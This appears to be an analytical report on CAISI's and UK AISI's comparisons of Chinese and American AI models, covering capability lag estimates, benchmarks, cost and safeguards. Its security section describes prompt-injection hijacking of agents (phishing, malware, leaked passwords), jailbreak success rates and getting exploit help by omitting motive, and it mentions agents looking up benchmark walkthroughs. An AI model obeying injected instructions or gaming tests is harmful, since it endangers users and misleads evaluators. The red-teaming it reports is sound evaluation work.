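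Suppose half of the challenges are easy and half are hard, and GPT-5.5 solves 95% of the easy ones and 47% of the hard ones, for an overall score of 71%. If DeepSeek's odds of solving each challenge are one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's, it solves 57% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, for an overall score of 32%. These overall scores match the published ones. Averaging hides most of the 14-fold difference in odds because there is little room to show a difference on tasks that one model almost always solves or the other almost never does.

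Averaging explains the overall seven-point gap on SWE-Bench Verified less convincingly. With a 14-fold ratio, the two models can differ by as much as 58 percentage points on a task of medium difficulty (79% against 21%). A gap of only seven points is possible if nearly all the tasks are either so easy that both models solve them or so hard that neither does. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs than at hacking, and that a single ability score does not describe it very well.

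Readers would need the result for each task, or at least the estimated difficulties, to choose between these explanations, and CAISI published neither. DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking challenges also depends partly on the same method, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used item response theory to estimate the score on the full set. The score is therefore not an independent check on the rating.

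CAISI also does not say how it fits partial credit into its formula. The formula in the appendix covers answers that are simply right or wrong, but PortBench uses continuous scoring. The evaluation leaves out most of the results from the older benchmarks behind the chart. CAISI promised a longer account of its method in May. The July assessment filled in several details, such as the weighting of tokens and the models used for the trend lines, but it did not include task-level data either.

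CAISI has reason to withhold some of this because publishing a private test would ruin it. NIST offers a compromise in its own guidance to evaluators: sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. CAISI could do that for PortBench and presumably release much more for the public benchmarks.

### Where the eight months come from

The lag comes from matching DeepSeek V4 Pro with an earlier American model. CAISI found that DeepSeek performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, so American models had reached that level eight months earlier. CAISI's trend lines show about the same lag.

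The match is hard to verify because CAISI's table of ratings omits GPT-5, which appears only on the chart. But CAISI had published scores for GPT-5 in December 2025, when it evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI was still using four of the tests from that evaluation in May, and DeepSeek V4 Pro outscored GPT-5 on all four: 74% to 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA, 96% to 92% on SMT 2025, and 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME 2025.

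These comparisons are rough because CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. Still, if DeepSeek was ahead on four tests but level overall, it was presumably behind on others. These were most likely the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it trailed GPT-5.5 by the most. The eight-month figure therefore depends heavily on a few tests, two of which outsiders cannot inspect.

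The ratings also show roughly how much an error in DeepSeek's rating would change the lag. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was rated 999. If GPT-5 was at about 800, the American frontier gained about 200 points in those six months, or 33 a month. At that pace, an error of 28 points would change the lag by a little under a month, and an error of 100 points, which a different choice of tests could easily produce, would change it by about three months.

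A lag found by matching also doesn't depend on how good the newest American model is, because it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. GPT-5.5 could have scored 1100 or 1500 in May, and DeepSeek would still have matched GPT-5 and been eight months behind. An official who hears the lag in months but not the leader's current 460-point lead could miss a sudden jump by the leader.

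### What moves the answer

#### The weight of each domain

In May, CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. If we count only the nine tests in the table, the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, each make up 20% of the total. The three mathematics tests make up less than 7% each.

DeepSeek V4 Pro would have looked at most two months behind if only mathematics had counted, because it beat Opus 4.6 on all three math tests. It would have looked much worse if only hacking had counted, since it scored 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6. Weighting each area equally is a reasonable default, but it does not reflect what a government cares about most. A defense official might want hacking to count for half of the overall score, and an economic adviser might ignore it.

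CAISI partly dealt with this in July by fitting a separate rating for hacking. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to a model from December 2025 and similar at hacking to one from February 2026, so the lag was about six months overall and four months at hacking. Results can also vary within a single domain. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but the gap was somewhat larger on long simulated attacks, as Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465*.

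#### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. The score can no longer reflect further progress, so a follower appears to catch up even if the leader is still improving faster. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, was close to that point in CAISI's December 2025 evaluation. All seven models scored between 85% and 91% on it, while their scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, ranged from 17% to 74%.

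Item response theory reduces this problem but does not remove it. How much one answer reveals about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving the task. This value is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time and about 0.04 for one that it solves 96% of the time. The mathematics tests therefore probably influence the ratings much less than their official one-fifth weight suggests, at least among the strongest models. Most of the influence comes from tests that the models still often fail, and DeepSeek did worst on those tests.

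Small changes in a score also matter more near the top of the scale. For its mathematics tests in July, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A fall from 97% to 90% cuts the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.6, so a rating based on that test alone would drop by more than 200 points because of a change in the instructions. Faulty questions can distort ratings by similar amounts. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, the score for solving 53 of its 55 problems. The other two may be very hard, or the answer key may be wrong.

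#### Private tests

Evaluators call a secret test set a held-out benchmark. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data and stops a model from looking them up during the test. CAISI has found AI agents solving Cybench challenges by looking up walkthroughs online. SWE-Bench Verified has a similar weakness, because its bugs come from public software whose later versions contain the fixes.

CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it. In each task, the model receives a working command-line tool (a program operated by typing commands) and must rewrite it in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden checks on the new version and counts how many it passes. The May suite also included ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private set, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

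DeepSeek V4 Pro scored seven points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and 34 points below it on PortBench, a private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as DeepSeek on both tests (73% and 41%, against DeepSeek's 74% and 44%). PortBench is probably better at separating strong models from middling ones, though it is also possible that both developers trained their models on the public test. A private test protects against such contamination, but a low score on it does not prove that contamination raised a model's score on another test.

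The choice between public and private tests affects the measured lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model appeared to be only about two months behind.

#### Changes in the suite

CAISI's December 2025 evaluation used eight benchmarks in four domains and reported plain percentages, with no rating and no lag in months. By May CAISI had added abstract reasoning and replaced the hacking tests with a harder one. In July it dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The overall chart went from 16 benchmarks to 15.

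CAISI has to update the suite because tests saturate, but a change in the lag from one report to the next may then partly reflect the change in tests. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 removed one of DeepSeek's weakest results. It also reduced the number of domains to four, and CAISI did not restate the weights. If the domains still counted equally, hacking's share of the total rose from a fifth to a quarter.

CAISI can limit this problem by rating old and new models together each time, as it seems to do. Comparing points on the latest chart is then a better way to track the lag than comparing May's estimate of eight months with a figure from July.

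Even an unchanged test can give slightly different results. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 assessment and 24% two weeks later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither document explains the small difference, which is equivalent to about 26 points on this one test.

#### A matching model or a trend line

New models come out every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same rating as an American one. When its rating falls between those of two American models, analysts have to choose which one to measure the lag from. The lag is shorter if they choose the better model, because it came out later.

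*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, estimates in several ways how far Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, lags behind American models. On Epoch AI's index, comparing it with the two neighboring American models gives lags of 4.4 and 5.3 months, while comparing trend lines through each country's best models gives 6.1 months. The choice of index changes the result more than the choice of method. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to everyday agent and coding tasks, the trend lines are only 2.9 months apart.

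CAISI fits a straight trend line to each country's results, using only models that set a new record for that country. In July it started both lines with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering). A trend line evens out the effect of when models happen to be released, so it is probably the better guide to the general pace. It is a worse guide to sudden changes, because one unusual model has little effect on a line fitted to many.

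If the two lines have different slopes, the lag depends on the score at which it is measured. Suppose American ratings pass 400 in January 2025 and rise by 50 points a month, while Chinese ratings pass 400 in July 2025 and rise by 40 a month. The lag is six months at 400 points, eight at 800 and ten at 1200. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited CAISI's May chart as evidence of a widening gap like this one. Whether the gap widens depends on small differences in slope, which depend on the starting date and on which models count as records.

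All of these figures are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it requires a forecast. In the example above, when American ratings reach 800 in September 2025, the Chinese line is eight months from that level. But a Chinese model that reaches 480 that same month is only a little over six months behind by the backward-looking measure.

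### Unequal access to the two countries' models

CAISI gets American and Chinese models in different ways. In July it accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled.

Running a model yourself leaves more room for mistakes, and a mistake would usually lower the Chinese score. CAISI guarded against this by using the developers' recommended settings and repeating tests for which the developers had published results. For GLM-5.2, it ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve its customers the same version. The repeated tests showed no serious loss from the compression.

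Z.ai cannot see the PortBench questions when CAISI tests a Z.ai model on CAISI's own servers, but when CAISI sends the questions to an American model through a cloud service, the company that operates the service might be able to read them.

The treatment of safeguards also differs, but both countries' models ran under similar conditions. For the capability tests in July, CAISI used American models with their system-level safeguards off, meaning the filters outside the model that block dangerous requests or answers. The refusals that developers had trained into the models stayed on. Downloaded Chinese models likewise have trained refusals but no outside filters.

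Leaving the filters on would have lowered the American models' scores on hacking tests and made the lag look shorter. Those scores would be useful to someone comparing what a criminal could get hold of, but not to an official comparing what each country can build.

Test results can be less precise when a model's weights are not available, as happened with Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot AI, announced the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a few hacking tests and estimated its overall hacking rating from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench alone. The other models' ratings came from more tasks of more kinds, so the newest and most interesting Chinese model had the widest confidence interval on the chart.

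#### Counting unreleased models on one side

The May chart covered only publicly released models. In July, the captions no longer included that restriction, and CAISI's table of scores had a column for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organizations. The comparison included no unreleased Chinese models.

Adding such a model to the American side does not always change the lag. According to scaling01, Mythos Preview did not change the match for Kimi K3, which was far below it. It does make the American trend line steeper and raise the level that China has to reach. According to scaling01's projection, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months from its launch.

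The measured lag between countries also depends on the date from which analysts count. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but a model of that name had been available to its employees since February 24. When a Chinese model matches it, the lag will be six weeks longer if analysts count from the February date.

Dating the leading model from its internal completion but the trailing model from its release exaggerates the lag. Suppose OpenAI had finished GPT-5 two months before releasing it. Counting from that earlier date would put DeepSeek V4 Pro ten months behind instead of eight. But DeepSeek presumably also finished its model some time before releasing it. If that gap was also two months, the lag between the two completions is eight months.

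A chart of public releases can also make China look closer than it is, if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. CAISI can see some unreleased American models but no unreleased Chinese ones, so even its private estimate would compare unreleased American models with released Chinese ones.

### NIST's platform for unpublished test data

On July 27, 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that could eventually supply more private tests. A separate part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs it. Outside organizations give NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them all on the same hidden data and scores them the same way.

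This arrangement addresses two weaknesses of CAISI's suite. The questions come from specialists who need the answers in their own work, and NIST can keep adding harder questions as models learn to solve the old ones. Data providers get careful measurements of how leading models perform on their own problem without building a testing system. Developers learn how their models compare with others.

The first three tasks involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. None measures hacking or weapons knowledge, and three tasks would be far too few for a national rating. The program will accept very few additional tests and models in its first phase. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new data.

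NIST will publish the scores and protect the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not secret. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, and the published conditions do not exclude foreign companies. A Chinese developer willing to let an American agency test its model could in principle submit one that it has not released, which would give NIST the kind of access that CAISI lacks.

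## What the published comparisons found and how far they can be trusted

CAISI published five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, plus a joint one with UK AISI. In the first four, the Chinese models trailed the best American ones in capability. The results on cost and security were more mixed, and by the summer of 2026 some favored the Chinese models.

### Capability

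In its first report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and censorship.

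The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, but the size of its lead varied widely. In a table CAISI published that December, GPT-5 solved 74% of the Cybench hacking challenges and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a nearly saturated knowledge test, they scored 90% and 89%. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the table's eight benchmarks. These scores were a good reason to choose V3.1 over gpt-oss for anything except hacking.

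Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description fits poorly with CAISI's own table. Kimi's largest gain over V3.1 was on a hacking test, CVE-Bench, where it scored 51% against V3.1's 37%, although the two models had the same Cybench score. Kimi gained about seven points on each mathematics test, and its 93% on SMT 2025 was the highest score of any model in the table, including GPT-5. It was clearly behind on work that takes an agent many steps, scoring 56% on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, against 67% for Opus 4.

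DeepSeek V4 Pro was the first model for which CAISI published a lag in months. In May 2026, CAISI put the lag at eight months, while DeepSeek's own results implied two. DeepSeek had reported scores about level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science test GPQA-Diamond and did not accuse the company of inventing results. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to count. DeepSeek's report left out the hacking challenges, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst.

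Developers publish the tests that suit them. According to scaling01, Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking. CAISI's chart of its disagreement with DeepSeek has the same fault to a lesser degree. One panel shows the tests DeepSeek chose, and the other, according to its caption, shows tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The tests on which V4 Pro kept up appear only in the full table.

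CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, and released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). It rated the model as roughly equal to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in hacking. GPT-5.2 is about six months older than GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.6 is about four months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because the model scored 42% on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. Opus 4.6, which is older than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, had scored 60% in May.

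The lag fell from eight months to six between the two reports, but GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests that both models took, including PortBench, where it scored slightly lower. The exception was the hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and CAISI estimated 32% for DeepSeek. The two-month improvement may therefore be due in large part to the hacking results or to CAISI's changes to the test suite.

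CAISI's next solo assessment covered only hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, and on September 17 CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). NIST's list of CAISI publications includes no later assessment of a Chinese model, so CAISI's latest overall comparison of the two countries dates from July.

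The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

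### Security and safeguards

The harshest findings in the September 2025 report concerned security. CAISI built agents on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with. The agents followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

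Ten months later, GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI gave each model a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid attacks in them. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model and kept whichever worked best in a trial run. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, but Z.ai could have trained the model on these attacks, which weakens the evidence. CAISI also used software that invents new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. This test was small, with one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

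GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most of the 30 hacking requests CAISI gave it with a plainly malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten of ExploitBench's attack-building tasks, so an attacker could apparently get its help by leaving out the motive. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

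For these tests, CAISI left the American models' outside filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloaded them would. That is a fair comparison for a company deciding what to install on its own servers. It is less informative about Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test and which may have its own filters. A determined attacker can also alter an open model's weights to remove its refusals altogether, so a good refusal score mainly shows how hard it would be for a casual user to get the model to comply.

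Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Censorship

CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The underlying rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives V3.1's rates as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese.

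Language had a stronger effect on Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did not cover censorship.

CAISI counts how often a model repeats the Chinese government's claims, which fits its duty to look for foreign influence, but it does not count how often a model repeats the US government's claims. A low score for GPT-5 therefore does not establish that the model is politically neutral.

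### Cost

The two reports that compared costs reached opposite conclusions. In the September 2025 report, an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but it actually cost about 54% more, or a dollar for every 65 cents spent on the American model.

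By May 2026, DeepSeek was usually the cheaper option. CAISI looked for an American model similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro in ability and price per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks. On tasks that both models solved, its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

The cost comparison depends on the kind of work because the two companies price tokens differently. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, against $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. Its price for new input was more than twice as high ($1.74 against $0.75), but its price for input the model had already processed was about a fifth as high ($0.0145 against $0.075). A job in which an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones and rereads 9.7 million would cost about $1.36 with DeepSeek and $1.85 with GPT-5.4 mini, or 27% less with DeepSeek. A single request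 with a long document and a short answer would cost more with DeepSeek.

The choice of American model affects the comparison even more than the prices do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the Chinese models with larger, closed models of similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These figures are based on advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the Chinese models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

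### Adoption

Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000%, from a low starting point, between R1's release in January 2025 and CAISI's first report. A month after its own release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as the American model gpt-oss. This implies that gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads in its first month as R1.

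Download counts are a rough measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and an automated system can download the same files every night.

### Whether the gap is widening

In May 2026, The Decoder compared two charts that seemed to contradict each other. The American and Chinese trend lines moved apart on CAISI's chart, while the gap between them stayed about the same on a chart from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models.

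CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which describes a fairly steady lag, and did not say that the gap was growing. The difference in scores can grow while the lag stays the same if both countries speed up. An eight-month lag is 160 points when scores rise by 20 points a month, and 280 when they rise by 35. Because CAISI fitted straight lines, diverging lines do imply a lengthening lag, but the change could easily be too small to establish from a few record-setting models.

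Part of the contradiction may come from the different scales. The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, while CAISI's ratings have no ceiling. Suppose the best American model improves from 60% to 90% on some test while the best Chinese model improves from 40% to 70%. The gap stays at 20 percentage points, but on a rating scale like CAISI's it grows from about 141 points to about 235, because percentage points near 100 are harder to gain.

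Different scales cannot explain why two indexes disagree about a lag measured in months, though. Stretching a scale leaves the models in the same order, so a Chinese model still falls between the same two American ones. When scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with neighboring American models, the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. That difference must come from the tests, weights or settings.

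The choice of tests probably accounts for most of the difference. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models have become very good at both. Kimi K3 tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. An index would therefore show China either level with the United States or more than half a year behind, depending on whether it was built on tasks like chip coding or on very hard mathematics.

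Chinese developers may also train specifically for the popular coding tests, or on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. scaling01 suggests both as reasons for the rapid progress on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025. Such training can produce real skill at everyday coding but much less skill at unfamiliar problems. That could explain the larger gaps on CAISI's private tests, but those tests may also be harder.

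The way a test is run can affect the results as much as the choice of test. *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's notes on the model, reports that Z.ai ran ExploitBench in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave the model credit for everything it achieved in any of three runs. CAISI used a simple common agent in its July tests. Because the agents differed and extra attempts raise a model's chance of success, Z.ai's figure is not directly comparable with CAISI's.

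Some trackers report the gap as a percentage, which is even more sensitive to the choice of tests. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures as 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the figure at around 3% by October. A 3% gap can coexist with a lag of several months, because the percentage varies widely between tests. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2% behind GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, 17% behind on the average of all nine tests, and 44% behind on PortBench.

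### Where the gap stood in late 2026

The table lists estimates of how far the leading Chinese model lagged when it came out.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Abilities measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
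| scaling01, from Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mostly agent work and coding | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, from Epoch AI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Overall | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The most recent estimate, in the last row, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Most of the estimates fall between four and seven months, which is probably the best range for late 2026. The range is more reliable for hacking than for overall ability, because none of the overall figures covers a model released after July.

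It is also close to the older figures. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used other organizations' data to put the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 8 months. In UK AISI's own hacking tests, the lag fell more clearly, from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4 to 7 months for those released in 2026.

UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has few such simulations. It also thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not tune anything for them.

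UK AISI cautions that the narrowing may not continue. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and the 2026 Chinese models it tested had caught up only with models from before those jumps. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. But Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag puts GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview launched. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack on its own, as Mythos Preview can, but succeeds less often.

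scaling01 thinks the usual estimates are too short, partly because American companies were holding back their strongest models in July while the legal position was uncertain, though Chinese companies may have been holding models back too.

### The charge of political bias

The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" but gave no evidence. There is some in how the first report was presented. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the result showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

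CAISI's report was much more careful than Lutnick's description of the results. According to its disclaimers, quoted by MeriTalk, the measurements have known methodological limitations, and including a model is not a claim of its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". Lutnick's description fits the hacking results, where the best DeepSeek model was more than 30 points behind, but not the MMLU-Pro results, where the difference was about a point.

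For politics to have distorted the scores, CAISI would have had to choose tests after seeing the results, handicap the Chinese models, or suppress results it disliked. CAISI says it committed to its suite of tests in advance, but the May evaluation includes no dated copy of the list, so readers have to take its word for it. In July, however, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest tests, which suggests it wasn't choosing tests to make China look bad. As for handicapping, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings, and in July it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores.

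The case that CAISI suppressed findings is weaker still. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its nearest American equivalent, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. CAISI's later releases on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did not include a statement from Lutnick.

Outside results also agree with CAISI's. UK AISI used its own short tasks and matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model as CAISI did, Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Epoch AI, which did not work with CAISI on its estimate, found a longer lag in hacking for GLM-5.3 than CAISI found for GLM-5.2. An agency trying to exaggerate the American lead would also be unlikely to publish a lag of only four months.

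Any bias is more likely to be in what CAISI chose to test and how it framed the results. CAISI tests Chinese models for government propaganda and has published no equivalent test for American claims. MeriTalk points out that the first report left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language. Including it might have made the American models look worse. CAISI's announcement had "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title, and its summary said DeepSeek lagged in adoption, although the same announcement reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly elevenfold.

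### What outsiders can reproduce

Chinese models' scores on public tests are the easiest to check. Anyone can get the models' weights and most of the benchmarks, including the software bugs, the science questions, the mathematics problems and both hacking tests from July. CAISI published its token budgets and used Inspect, a public software package for running evaluations. A university with enough hardware could rerun GLM-5.2 on the hacking challenges and check whether it scores about 39%.

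The American scores are harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic can update or withdraw a model at any time, and for the July capability tests they gave CAISI versions without the outside filters. A customer who repeats the hacking tests may get a lower score because a filter blocks some of the work, so only another tester with similar access could settle a dispute about those figures.

Outsiders can partly check the cost results because CAISI published the token prices it used, but a full check would also require the number of tokens each model used on each task. They cannot rerun PortBench, the July hijacking test or the safeguard tests, all of which are private. Secrecy is hard to avoid for the biology questions, because a published list of the questions that worry the government would help people who want to cause harm.

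CAISI's estimate of the lag in months can be only partly checked. Nobody can recompute its ratings without the task-level results, but anyone can build a similar index from public scores, as Epoch AI has done. Such an index can show whether CAISI's estimate is plausible, but not how much of the eight-month lag in May came from PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

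## What a government gains from comparing its country with others

A government can compare most models without asking their developers for access. It can pay to use released American models online and download Chinese open-weight models. scaling01 used Epoch AI's public index to estimate that Kimi K3 was about five months behind the American frontier, close to CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2. Access agreements are therefore useful only for what they add to comparisons that outsiders can already make.

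### What access adds

An agreement can add four things: unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards, tests in classified settings, and the developer's own explanations.

A government learns the most from testing unreleased models, although it can calculate a lag without them, because the older American model that matches a new Chinese one is nearly always public by then. It cannot tell from released models how far the American frontier has moved since they came out. An official who saw Mythos Preview in March 2026, before its launch, would have known, unlike an outside analyst, that the American lead in hacking was about to jump.

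Access to versions with fewer safeguards matters mainly for hacking tests, because the filters on the versions sold to customers would make American models score too low. Mathematics problems do not set off these filters, so a paying customer can measure mathematical ability about as well as CAISI can.

Classified tests would let a government compare what different countries' models know about weapons. The U.S. government can already test the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by copying its weights onto a classified network, but it needs American companies' cooperation to test their models. CAISI has published how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in overall ability and hacking, but not in biology or chemistry. If the government has made a comparison in those two fields, it has kept the results private.

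The developer's explanations probably add the least. Engineers can tell a tester that a model failed because of a wrong setting, or that its training data included a public test. This is useful, but Chinese developers publish some of the same information with their model weights, including the recommended settings that CAISI used.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the fullest official account of why the government wants comparisons. It was published a month after the Commerce Department gave CAISI its six duties, and its recommendations on foreign systems largely repeat those duties. It adds that CAISI should work with the national security agencies and look at the use of adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure.

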